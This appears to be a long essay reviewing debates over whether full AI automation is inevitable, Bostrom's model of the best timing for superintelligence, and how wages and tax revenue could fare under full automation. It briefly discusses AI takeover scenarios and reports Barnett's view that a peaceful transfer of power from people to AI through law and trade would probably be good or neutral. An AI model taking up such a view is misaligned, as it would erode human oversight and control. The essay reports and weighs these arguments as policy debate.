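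Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism*, published three weeks after the essay, is the most detailed reply. Drago, a co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, points out that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. A lack of draught animals does not fully explain this, since people can push carts themselves, and the Incas had llamas but used them to carry loads rather than pull carts. The ancient Greeks built a geared device for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. This gap of some 1,500 years conflicts with the theory's claim that invention follows quickly.

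But the Aztecs could do without carts only while they were isolated. The Spanish and their local allies conquered them two years after Cortés arrived. Wheels had little to do with the conquest, but it illustrates how a better-armed rival can end a society's freedom to ignore a technology. No major economy is isolated today. The case for inevitability therefore rests mainly on competition, and the examples of independent invention add little to it.

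### Nuclear power, cloning and other exceptions

People have held back some technologies, such as nuclear power, but the founders argue that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, oil, gas and dams do the same job at nearly the same cost. They consider nuclear weapons a better test because nothing can replace them, and many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. The founders also list other restrictions that failed. Catholic monarchies censored the printing press but could not stop Protestantism, Britain banned the export of industrial machines but smugglers took the designs abroad, and American controls on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s.

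Proponents of this argument accept that human cloning looks like a real counterexample. But a clone takes decades to grow up, so a country that abstains loses nothing for a long time, and cloning has been feasible for only about one human generation.

Drago calls this argument unfalsifiable, because any technology that people develop counts as decisive and any they forgo counts as unimportant. That goes a little too far, since we can often judge in advance whether a technology offers a quick, large advantage that nothing else provides, and then see whether states give it up. Biological weapons come close to such a test. The United States abandoned its programme in 1969, and most countries later joined a treaty banning them. The Soviet Union signed too, but secretly ran an enormous programme. The United States still did not restart its own, partly because it didn't know how much the Soviets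 were doing.

Even nuclear weapons support a narrower conclusion than the founders draw, because governments could not undo the invention but had a great deal of control over what followed. In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine do now. A commenter on *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, where the AI researcher criticised the essay, notes that the number of warheads has fallen since the Cold War and that states have managed not to use them.

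Another commenter there gives the example of silk, which brought China great wealth. The emperors seem to have executed people who revealed how to make it, and the secret took centuries to spread west after trade along the Silk Road began. So even a very profitable technology can spread slowly, though keeping a secret is much harder now, and China was guarding a monopoly rather than giving silk up.

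How well the other examples apply to AI depends on what a government is trying to control. Anyone could copy encryption software at almost no cost, and the same is true of AI models whose weights are already public. Training the strongest new models takes huge computing clusters, which are far easier to find and restrict than copies of software.

If governments could delay AI for as long as they have delayed cloning, the delay would also be very valuable. Amodei hopes for one or two extra years of safety work, while a delay of a generation would give researchers more than twenty.

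### Could AI that assists workers compete?

The founders use the example of cleaning rooms. A worker with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. Office work has a similar limit. If a person must do 10% of a job, AI that does the other 90% instantly makes that person at most ten times as productive, but this limit disappears if AI can do the last 10% too.

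Drago answers with renewable energy. For a long time fossil fuels had no good substitute either, but governments subsidised solar power before it could compete, and it became cheaper as manufacturers made more of it. He thinks AI that assists people could improve in the same way, because it has more potential customers than AI that replaces them and so its makers would get faster feedback. He wants developers to start now, since people who have lost their jobs can't pay for tools. (Workshop Labs builds AI for individual users, so he has something to sell too.)

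The comparison with solar power shows that people can create a substitute where none existed, which the founders overlook. But subsidies only had to bring down the price of solar power, because it does the same job as electricity from coal. A worker with an AI assistant still needs sleep and a salary, however cheap the assistant becomes. Assisted workers will probably keep their jobs longest where customers or the law require a person.

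Drago also relied on AI agents being poor at whole jobs, but this argument has weakened since October 2025. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete online freelance projects from start to finish, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports that the success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. AI still failed most projects, but assistive tools may have less time to establish themselves than Drago expected.

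A law requiring human workers could protect a country's workers, but it might put the country at a disadvantage against others without such a law. Avoiding full automation therefore depends largely on whether countries can act together.

### Can countries learn to act together?

Kulveit argues that the founders treat humanity's present lack of coordination as permanent. He agrees that humanity is not well coordinated now, but he thinks coordination is improving and that a civilisation able to act on shared intentions could choose which technologies to develop. He describes a race between people building tools for coordination and people trying to make human labour worthless.

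One sceptic in the discussion replies that such a change would take 100 or 500 years, while the problem will arrive in 10 to 50. That may be too pessimistic, since governments agreed in 1987 to cut the chemicals responsible for the hole in the ozone layer, two years after scientists reported it. An agreement on AI would be much harder, because manufacturers could develop substitutes for those chemicals and no government expected to dominate the world by keeping them. On present timelines, there may also be little chance to improve at coordination first.

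Still, the founders assume too quickly that holding back always puts a competitor at a disadvantage. In a trust dilemma, it does so only if the others race. A country that gives up a dangerous technology alone may fall behind, but countries might still accept a joint limit.

Belief in inevitability can also make such a limit harder to reach. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that confidence in an AI transformation depends more on a view of history than on technical knowledge, and that this confidence creates pressure to move first. The belief dates back at least to 1909, when the historian Henry Adams, starting from the growth of coal output, predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 1993 the computer scientist Vernor Vinge argued that competition would make people stop at nothing to be first to superintelligence,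 because the winner had so much to gain. A government that accepts Vinge's argument will expect its rivals to cheat on any agreement and may never propose one.

Barnett himself used to think the future was more open. In a 2023 comment that Kulveit quotes, he described people gradually handing all real power to AI. He called this outcome very bad but put its probability at no more than 50%, mainly because AI could help people foresee it and act to prevent it. Barnett replied that he still largely agrees with that comment but should have distinguished violent takeovers, which he opposes, from peaceful transfers of power through law and trade, which he thinks would probably be good or at least neutral. This distinction concerns which outcomes are bad and doesn't show that any of them is inevitable.

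### If automation is inevitable, why hurry?

A person can accept the founders' view of where technology is heading and still reject their conclusion. Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, agrees that technology largely determines what kind of society people live in, but argues that how society gets there matters. Keller thinks Britain was always going to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while in India millions of people lost their homes and hundreds of thousands died. A commenter on Kulveit's post makes the same point by noting that a car travelling at 60 miles an hour can stop by braking or by hitting a wall.

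The path to full automation could still vary in several ways. Developers could learn to control AI before or after they hand it most of the work. Defences against cyberattacks could be built before the attacks come, since, as Drago remarks, building stronger defences doesn't require stronger weapons. Governments could pass laws on income and ownership while workers still have the power to demand them. Keller acknowledges that delay can also kill people, for example by keeping safer self-driving cars off the road, but thinks that speeding up increases every risk of the transition because society has less time to prepare.

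The founders' essay ends by inviting software engineers to "help accelerate the inevitable". Drago finds this inconsistent because nobody needs to work for a cause that is inevitable, and compares the founders to Marx, who considered revolution a law of history but wrote a pamphlet urging workers to start one.

This objection succeeds only if the date of full automation is fixed, as well as the fact that it will happen. Somebody would eventually have developed a vaccine against Covid-19, but the scientists who had one ready within a year saved many lives. The founders can likewise consistently believe that full automation is certain and that their work brings it closer. Their moral case depends on their work affecting the date, because they promise medical cures for people alive today, and hurrying can help those people only if the cures arrive sooner.

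But if effort can bring the date of full automation forward, the date is not inevitable, and other efforts might push it back. Mechanize's *How to fully automate software engineering* describes the shortage of realistic training environments as a coming bottleneck, which the company wants to remove to speed up full automation. Leaving it in place would presumably slow automation down. The founders admit that barriers can cause delay, but they offer only a choice between hastening automation and waiting for others to do it, leaving out the option of slowing it down.

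They could reply that speeding up AI is easier than delaying it, because one company can speed it up alone, while a long delay requires most leading developers, or their governments, to cooperate. This is a serious practical difficulty, and it may mean that only short delays are realistic, but it does not make them worthless.

The history they cite also suggests that one company's work makes little difference. If Bell had never filed his patent, the world would have had Gray's telephone. Suppose that without Mechanize a competitor would have sold equally good environments three months later, and that environments account for a tenth of the progress towards full automation. Mechanize then brings full automation forward by about nine days. The argument that somebody else would have done it anyway therefore reduces the company's credit for earlier cures and its responsibility for the lost preparation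 time in the same proportion.

Barnett has a better defence than inevitability. In his reply to Kulveit, he doubts that a pause would make a violent AI takeover much less likely, and he considers the risk low enough to be justified by the lives that faster progress would save. If a pause would add so little safety, automating sooner could be better even though delay is possible. To judge that, we need to know what people would do with the extra time and how many would die waiting, and the history of the telephone isn't evidence about either.

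## The argument that delay costs lives

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and old age. If advanced AI could prevent those deaths, each year of delay would mean tens of millions more deaths. Barnett considers this a strong reason to hurry, and Bostrom has modeled mathematically how long it is worth waiting. But Bostrom also wrote the best-known argument that safety matters far more than speed.

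### Astronomical waste

In his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom asked what humanity loses by delaying if possible future people count as much as people alive today. A civilisation that spread to other stars could use their energy to support enormous numbers of people. Barnett, summarising the argument, puts the total at far more than 10^23 lives. Every year before the expansion begins, the stars give off energy that nobody uses, which seems to be a reason to hurry.

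Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay wastes only a tiny part of what they offer, while extinction wastes all of it. If people could use the stars for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1% of the total, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of about that length. People alive today hardly affect the result, because with 10^23 lives at stake, cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point saves 10^15 lives on average, more than 100,000 times the present population.

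Speed and safety may not always conflict. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster progress in all technologies could lower total risk by shortening the dangerous period.

Bostrom's 2003 paper also made an exception for anyone who cares only about people already alive. Speed matters on that view, because those people may die of old age before the technology arrives. Someone who holds it has to weigh deaths from ageing against the risk of a catastrophe, a calculation Bostrom carried out in 2026.

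### If AI replaced humanity

In January 2026 Barnett gave two reasons to leave the far future out of the decision. One is that nobody can predict it. Experts disagree about what a housing policy will do over 20 years, and nobody would believe a government that justified a devastating war by its benefits over the next billion years. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thinks extinction is an exception. A government can't foresee most of what will happen to its country in a century, but it knows the country won't exist if everyone dies.

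Barnett's other reason is meant to deal with that exception. A huge asteroid could leave the Earth lifeless, but an AI that destroyed humanity would still exist, and might build its own civilisation and spread to the stars. Barnett calls this a catastrophe of replacement. It would be terrible for the eight billion people it killed, but it would not leave the universe empty, so he thinks we should compare those deaths with the lives AI could save.

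This works only if a civilisation of AIs would be worth almost exactly as much as a human one. With 10^23 lives at stake, a difference of one part in a trillion would amount to 100 billion lives. Nobody knows which civilisation would be better. AIs might not be conscious, in which case nobody would be there to enjoy their civilisation. Bostrom has called this a Disneyland without children. Barnett sees no reason why only biological brains should produce a mind that matters, and AIs might even live better lives than people do. One reason to expect an AI civilisation to be worse is that an AI that had killed eight billion people who wanted to live would have shown little concern for the welfare of others, and it might treat other AIs the same way.

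Barnett also doubts that a delay would have a lasting effect, since it might only postpone AI taking control. But if people used the delay to learn how to build AI that keeps good goals, the effect could last as long as the AI did.

So Barnett has shown that the far future's effect on the decision depends on a guess about the minds of future AIs. That dependence is a reasonable ground for considering the people alive today separately, but it does not show that the far future cancels out.

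### What a year of delay costs

At 170,000 deaths a day, 62 million people die each year, or about 0.76% of the world's population. If we count only lives and assume AI would prevent every death as soon as it arrived, a year's delay breaks even when it cuts the risk of extinction by 0.76 percentage points. If AI could prevent only half of all deaths, the figure would be 0.38 points. Slow distribution would not remove the loss from delay, because even if cures took ten years to reach everyone, a year's delay would still make each of them arrive a year later.

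Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk by ten percentage points. He would reject a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because "nearly a billion people" would die in the meantime. At the present death rate, the figure would be 620 million, but his conclusions still hold. The one-year delay would prevent about 13 times as many deaths as it caused, and the ten-year delay would cause more than seven times as many as it prevented.

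Many proposals fall between these two. Amodei hopes for one or two extra years of safety work. A two-year delay would lead to 124 million deaths, so it would have to cut the risk by 1.5 percentage points to be worth it. If the risk is 10%, safety work has to bring it down to 8.5%, which seems a modest demand. If the risk is 1%, a two-year delay would not be worth it even if it removed the risk entirely.

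Barnett thinks the risk is very low and that a pause would hardly reduce it. He argues that planes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them widely and fixed what went wrong. That is a fair description of most technologies, but engineers could learn from a plane crash because almost everyone in the world survived it, which may not be true of an AI catastrophe.

Counting lives also gives a death at 85 the same weight as a death at 5. Ordinary medicine gives a person saved at 85 only a few more years, but treatments that reversed ageing might give them as many as a child would gain. The case for speed is therefore much stronger if AI can reverse ageing as well as cure diseases.

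### Bostrom's model

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that superintelligence can save lives. He compares the decision to develop it with that of a heart patient who must choose whether to have a dangerous operation now, wait for a better surgeon, or refuse. He objects to the comparison with Russian roulette because a person who refuses to play is safe, while everyone alive today is going to die. He takes a person-affecting view, judging outcomes by their effects on people who already exist, and leaves future generations for later work.

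The first version of the model allows only two choices, to launch superintelligence immediately or never. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries have roughly a 0.07% chance of dying each year, and anyone who kept that risk for life would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

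(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below 97%. That limit depends on how many years AI would add to the average life. If it added only 20, the limit would be 33%.

Launching now or never is an artificial choice, because safety work could reduce the risk while people wait. The best time to launch, if nobody dies after a successful launch, follows in four steps:

1. Let m be the yearly risk of dying, p the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and k the rate at which safety work reduces p.
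2. Waiting costs m × (1 − p) a year, because a person may die before a launch that would have gone well.
3. Waiting gains k × p a year, because the launch becomes safer.
4. The two are equal when p = m/(k + m). Above that level it is better to wait, and below it, to launch.

A life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to an annual death rate, m, of 2.5%. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, the equivalent continuous rate, k, is about 10.5%. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to m/(m + k), which is 2.5/13, or about 19%. Starting from 50%, that takes about nine years. A person's chance of living to see a successful launch would be 50% if the launch happened immediately, 64% if it happened after nine years, and 46% after thirty.

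Bostrom's own figure is 9.4 years, which is slightly longer because he includes a small risk of death after the launch. The table gives his results for other cases, with one misprint corrected.

| Yearly cut in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
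| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

A long delay makes sense only if the danger is great and safety work is fairly slow. A short delay is enough if the work goes quickly, and if it goes very slowly, people die waiting while safety improves little.

However, the model exaggerates how many lives short delays would lose. A death rate of 2.5% would mean about 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. Bostrom uses it because it gives the right average lifespan, but it spreads deaths evenly over time, when most people alive today will die decades from now. With the real rate of 0.76%, people should wait until the risk has fallen to about 7%. Allowing for today's population dying faster as it ages, the nine-year wait becomes roughly 17 years. With a starting risk of 20%, the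 wait grows from eight months to about nine years. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, the advice at a starting risk of 5% is still to launch immediately.

### Discounting, quality of life and risk

Bostrom then changes several assumptions. One change is to discount the future, so that a year of life counts for less the later it comes. At 3% a year, the 1,400 years after a successful launch are worth 33 years at full value, and the 40 years without AI are worth 18. A successful launch is then worth less than twice as much as life without AI, instead of 35 times as much. A second change makes life after AGI twice as good as life today. A third allows for people's dislike of gambling with their lives, since few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them.

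The table adds these changes one at a time. The waits come from the paper and are for a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year. The limits follow from the paper's formulas.

| Assumptions | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% | 9.4 years |
| Later years count less, by 3% a year | 44% | 11.3 years |
| Life after AGI is also twice as good | 72% | 6.7 years |
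| People also dislike gambling with their lives | 61% | 8.4 years |

The 97% figure therefore comes largely from giving a year of life in the 30th century the same weight as next year. The best waiting time changes much less, because it depends mainly on the chance of dying before the launch and the chance of dying from it. With all three changes, launching at the model's best time still carries a 21% chance of killing everyone.

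The model also assumes that everyone gets the treatments. If only 1% got them, average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to about 54, and the 97% limit would fall to 25%.

Death is the worst outcome that the model allows. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, cousin_it, objects that whoever controls the AI might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If failure meant 1,400 years of life as bad as life after success would be good, the highest acceptable risk of failure would fall from 97% to just under 49%. Bostrom notes, however, that a misaligned superintelligence might take over without killing everybody, in which case people alive today could tolerate a higher chance of a takeover.

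### Priority for the worse off

People of different ages should want different launch dates. Someone in their late eighties has roughly a 10% chance of dying each year. Under the simple rule, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, that person should want to wait only about three months, while a healthy 30-year-old should want to wait around 20 years. People who are ill or very poor also have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose if it fails.

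Many philosophers think that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom argues, without calculating the effect, that giving badly off people priority would probably bring the best launch date forward. People in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger, which might otherwise favour waiting.

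The conclusion would change if 70 years were enough for anyone, since the old would then have little to gain and the young a great deal to lose. Bostrom rejects this idea, which he thinks people find plausible because old age now brings illness and loneliness, problems the new treatments would be meant to cure. As evidence that old people value their remaining time even in hospital, he cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

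An older person may still prefer to wait for the sake of a grandchild. Bostrom replies that younger people also want to save their parents and grandparents, so these wishes may roughly cancel out.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

The calculations so far use a steady pace of safety work. Bostrom expects that work to speed up once AGI exists, because researchers could then study the actual system and use it to help them. In one version of the model, safety work cuts the risk by 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. A pause is then most useful just after AGI becomes available and before companies release it widely. Bostrom's advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach AGI quickly and then take more time over its release.

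Suppose that the risk is 50%, AGI is five years away, and safety work cuts the risk by 5% a year until then. Under the model, the best pause after AGI arrives is 1.3 years, which brings the risk down to about 20%. If developers could get AGI immediately, the best choice under the model would be to do so and then pause for the same 1.3 years. They would launch at a risk of about 26%, but five years earlier.

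Using safety tests to decide when to launch can work better than setting a fixed date. In the five-year example, averaged over many possible starting risks, testing lengthens the pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the risk at launch from about 20% to 17%. Testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to stop when a test goes badly.

Bostrom advises hurrying to AGI and then pausing. Any company can hurry alone, but whether it can pause depends on its rivals. He likes the idea of a leading developer using its lead to pause, because this needs no new authority and the pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. A four-month lead would be just long enough for the first and most productive stage, which cuts the risk by about 30%. Pausing for the year after that would require an agreement. If everyone hurried to AGI and then could not pause, they would face the full 50%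 risk in the example.

Bostrom is also wary of government-imposed pauses. Such a pause could drive the work underground or into military programmes, and if chips kept improving in the meantime, progress after the pause could be dangerously sudden. A temporary ban might also become permanent. One critic on LessWrong replies that many of these are ways a pause could fail, and that they don't show that going faster would be safer. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not support any particular policy.

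### Should only the living count?

The person-affecting premise drew the most criticism. Habryka calls it "deeply sociopathic" as a basis for decisions that affect a whole society. He argues that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

The word "sociopathic" is unfair to the view, which gives equal weight to everyone alive, including strangers. But Habryka is right that it has a very strange consequence. A pure person-affecting view that counts only people's welfare implies that no more children should ever be born if that would make life slightly better for everyone alive.

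In reply to comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom denies that the paper's moral view is his complete one. He compares moral judgement to a parliament of several theories, and says he wanted to know how one of them would vote. He adds that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on people in the distant future. Habryka answers that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to whether there are any.

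Another critic in that discussion compares two offers. Under the first, there is a 20% chance that everyone dies, and otherwise everyone lives for centuries. Under the second, 20% of people, about 1.6 billion, certainly die, and the rest live for centuries. The two are equally good under the basic model. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer the second, because the survivors could have children. Yet most people would call the second offer mass murder, so the critic asks how the first can be acceptable. Bostrom replies that killing people may be morally different from allowing a technology to develop, and that the second offer would leave some people with far shorter lives than others. Both replies have some merit, but a developer who launches a system with a known 20% chance of killing everyone is doing more than allowing a technology to develop.

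The same critic suspects that the model would postpone the launch for ever. If the recommended wait is three years today, it might still be three years when somebody runs the model again next year. This objection fails for the simple model because the risk will have fallen by next year, so the recommended wait will be two years.

### What living people want

Even people who care only about those now alive have to consider what those people want. Jan Kulveit objects that Bostrom's model counts only the length and quality of their lives, although many of them also want their children to be happy, humanity to continue, and the world to remain one they can understand. Bostrom accepts that people have such wishes. He thinks AI could help people understand the world by explaining things better, and he leaves the wish for humanity to continue to a separate analysis.

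The strength of that wish is disputed. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* cites falling birth rates and a survey by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, in which most people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked directly. But most did when told that the survivors' descendants would have much better lives than ours. The second question is more relevant here, because advocates of speed expect AI to make life much better.

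The case for a quick launch at moderate levels of risk holds only if people care almost nothing about whether humanity continues. Another commenter rebuilt Bostrom's model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that fell by 10% a year, the best wait rose from eight months to 11 years. Average life expectancy would still be 1,008 years, down from 1,120, and by the model's formula the risk of extinction at launch would drop from 19% to about 6%. All the launch dates in Bostrom's basic table became at least four years later.

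### Who would have to agree?

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström complains that Bostrom says nothing about how the whole world would consent to the risk, as a heart patient does before an operation. Requiring every person to agree would amount to a ban, so Häggström asks for a solid majority of the world's population. He expects that most people would think the question absurd if they were offered a life of 1,000 years in return for even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030.

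Häggström also accuses Bostrom of preparing a motte-and-bailey defence, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim here is that the world should hurry, and the modest one is that a particular moral theory would favour hurrying. The charge seems too harsh, because Bostrom states his assumptions clearly in the paper. But the comparison with surgery is easy to repeat without those assumptions, and a company that wanted to hurry would have a strong incentive to leave them out.

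Kulveit also raised the patient's right to choose, and Bostrom replies that a patient can use a calculation like his to decide. He expects the real decision about AI to come from a far from ideal process, and wants people to know which way to push it.

Delaying AGI also affects people who have not agreed to the delay. A dying woman who would gladly accept a 20% risk from AGI for the chance of a cure loses that chance if others decide to wait. Medical ethics, however, requires a surgeon to get consent for operating but not for declining to operate. The dying woman has a strong claim to medical research and to any treatment that exists, but it is much harder to argue that she has a right to expose eight billion other people to the same risk.

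### Longer lives without superintelligence

Bostrom replies to Yudkowsky and Soares that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies." For people alive today, that is true only if nothing else can stop ageing. If ordinary medicine halved the death rate, the nine-year wait in the simple model would become nearly 15 years. Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough would favour waiting. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch AGI, since most of them could expect to live that long.

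A critic on LessWrong objects that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, though it could change his conclusion more than many of the factors he models in detail. Another suggests cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them, which puts nobody else in danger. If everyone were frozen and had a 50% chance of revival, people who died before the launch would lose only about half as much on average, and the best wait would lengthen about as much as if the death rate halved.

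Bostrom replies in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that cryonics and longevity medicine would both be good ways to make a longer wait worthwhile. He thinks there is some chance that current cryonics methods already work, but almost nobody uses them. Longevity medicine would be easier to get people to use, but it has progressed slowly. AI weaker than superintelligence might speed it up, which he considers another reason for any pause to come late.

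Barnett doubts that specialised medical AI would achieve much. Spending more on medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, which also needed an industry able to supply large amounts of liquid helium. He expects cures for ageing and cancer to need general-purpose AI that can do many jobs across the economy, and he accepts that the same abilities make such AI dangerous. But even treatments that don't cure ageing affect the decision, because keeping more people alive for another ten years reduces the number of lives lost by spending those years on safety.

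## Who would gain if all work were automated

People whom AI cured of cancer or old age would still need an income. Most adults get most of theirs by working, and full automation would put that at risk. Barnett thinks wages will probably fall below what a person needs to stay alive, but he expects most people to become much richer anyway because they will have other sources of income. Whether he is right depends on who owns the machines and what governments do with the proceeds.

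### Why wages could collapse

Barnett explained the wage argument in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, published in January 2025, shortly before he co-founded Mechanize. In a competitive market, a worker earns roughly what one more worker adds to output. That amount shrinks as the number of workers grows, unless tools, buildings and land grow too. AI that can do any job is in effect a huge number of new workers, and companies can copy it as fast as they can get chips.

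A standard formula shows the effect:

output = technology × labour^0.6 × capital^0.3 × land^0.1

Capital here means machines and buildings. The exponents are invented, but with them workers earn 60% of all income, about their share in the United States. In this example, output starts at $100,000 per worker, so the wage is $60,000, and nobody can make more land.

| Labour, people and AI together | Capital | Technology | Output | Yearly wage |
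|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | ×1 | ×1 | ×1 | $60,000 |
| ×100 | ×1 | ×1 | ×16 | $9,500 |
| ×100 | ×100 | ×1 | ×63 | $37,900 |
| ×100 | ×100 | ×3 | ×189 | $113,600 |
| ×1,000,000 | ×1,000,000 | ×3 | ×754,000 | $45,200 |

If AI multiplies the workforce by 100 before anyone can build more factories, the wage falls by 84%. If the number of factories grows as fast as the workforce, the shortage of land still cuts wages by more than a third. Better technology can more than offset these losses, and Barnett thinks it may do so for many years. But technology can't improve for ever. Growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology stops improving, each new copy of the AI pushes wages down again.

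The problem is worse for food, because farms need land. In this formula, the amount of land a worker's wage can rent is inversely proportional to the number of workers, whatever happens to technology. With a million times as much labour, a wage of $45,200 would rent a millionth as much land as before. Before the Industrial Revolution, wages stopped falling at subsistence because hungry populations shrank. AI needs electricity instead of food, so the number of AI workers could keep growing even after people could no longer live on their wages. Barnett puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125.

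A common objection is that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. A lawyer who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because an hour of the lawyer's time is worth more in court. Barnett agrees that people could still find jobs, but we can't infer from this principle what the jobs would pay. If an AI can do an hour of a secretary's work for 50 cents, no employer who cares only about cost will pay a person more than that.

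### Economists who expect wages to hold up

Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, reaches a more hopeful result in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). In his model, a worker earns at most the value of the computing power needed to replace them. Wages don't fall to zero, because that computing power could be used to produce something else. But workers' share of total income shrinks towards zero as computing power grows. Eight billion human brains may perform up to about 10^28 calculations a second, while computers might eventually perform 10^54.

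Restrepo proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. Suppose some workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced exactly what they produce today. The move could not increase total output in an efficient economy, so they must already have been earning at least as much outside the zone as they would inside it.

The proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. Restrepo acknowledges that it fails if the zone has to compete with AI companies for land or energy. He adds that combined income from wages and land would still rise, as it does in the example above. When labour and capital grow a hundredfold and technology doesn't change, the wage falls by about $22,000, but land rent per original worker rises from $10,000 to $631,000. Someone who owned an average amount of land would be rich, but someone who owned none would be poorer than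 before.

Automation short of 100% could have the opposite effect on wages. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that if machines can never do one essential physical task, workers can keep a fixed share of income however large the economy grows. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that more automation would raise wages in all 12 industrial countries they studied, even as workers' share of output fell. Those estimates come from economies that still need people for most tasks, so they are a good reason to expect gains from partial automation, but not from the full automation Mechanize wants.

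### Living without wages

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, accept that wages will collapse and argue that most people will be vastly better off all the same:

1. Machines that replace every worker will also produce far more than workers do now. A tenfold rise in GDP is a "very conservative" estimate.
2. Most families own some property or investments, and in such a rich world even a little will pay for a comfortable retirement.
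3. Governments will look after the rest. Developed countries spent less than 10% of GDP on pensions, health care and other social programmes in the early 20th century, and now spend between 15% and 35%.
4. If American tax revenue also rose tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year.

The first step is plausible in the long run, but people could lose their jobs well before the economy grows tenfold. If an AI does a $60,000 job for $55,000, the employer saves only $5,000 but still has a reason to replace the worker. Even at 30% growth a year, the economy would take nearly nine years to grow tenfold. Workers who lost their jobs in the second year would need support while the economy was still less than twice its present size.

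The essay cites child labour as evidence that societies can give up work gracefully. As machines made families richer, parents sent their children to school instead of to work. But those children had parents to support them, and their schooling helped them when they grew up and took jobs. Retired people are a better precedent, because most will never work again and governments still pay them large pensions. They also vote, and they have children and grandchildren who pay taxes.

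### Would the tax money be there?

The United States has about 270 million adults, so paying each of them $150,000 a year would cost about $40 trillion annually. That is more than the economy produces today, but about 13% of what it would produce if output rose tenfold. The machines could easily supply this much, but the government would have to collect the money, and it now relies mainly on taxes on wages.

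The Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026) shows that individual income and payroll taxes brought in 85% of federal revenue in the first seven months of the 2026 fiscal year. Taxes withheld at source, mostly from pay, made up 67% of the total. Corporate income tax receipts fell by 24% in a year and supplied only about 7% of revenue over the first nine months, according to figures in The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026).

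If wages disappeared, most of that 67% would disappear too. But capital owners' income would grow even faster than GDP. They now get roughly 40% of American income, and if they got all of an income ten times as large, their income would grow 25-fold. The table starts from current federal revenue of about $5.5 trillion a year and shows how much future revenue depends on which taxes keep up with growth.

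| What happens to taxes | Federal revenue | Revenue per adult |
|---|---|---|
| Everything grows tenfold, as *Life after work* supposes | $55 trillion | $205,000 |
| Withheld taxes vanish and all others grow 25-fold | $45 trillion | $168,000 |
| Only corporate income tax survives, and it grows 25-fold | $9 trillion | $34,000 |

The federal government already spends about $27,000 per adult. It could therefore roughly afford a payment of $150,000 if it can tax every kind of capital income at least as well as it does today, but would fall far short if it can tax only company profits. Profits may also be hard to tax while the economy is growing fast. Under a law passed in 2025, American companies can deduct the full cost of most new equipment immediately, so a company that spent all its profits on robots might owe almost no tax.

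Capital can also leave a country that taxes it. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, who puts all new money into one when the other raises its tax. If capital earns 5% a year, the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after around a decade. If capital earns 100% a year, as it might when robots build robots, this takes a year at most. Today a country also needs skilled workers to attract factories, but factories run by robots could go anywhere.

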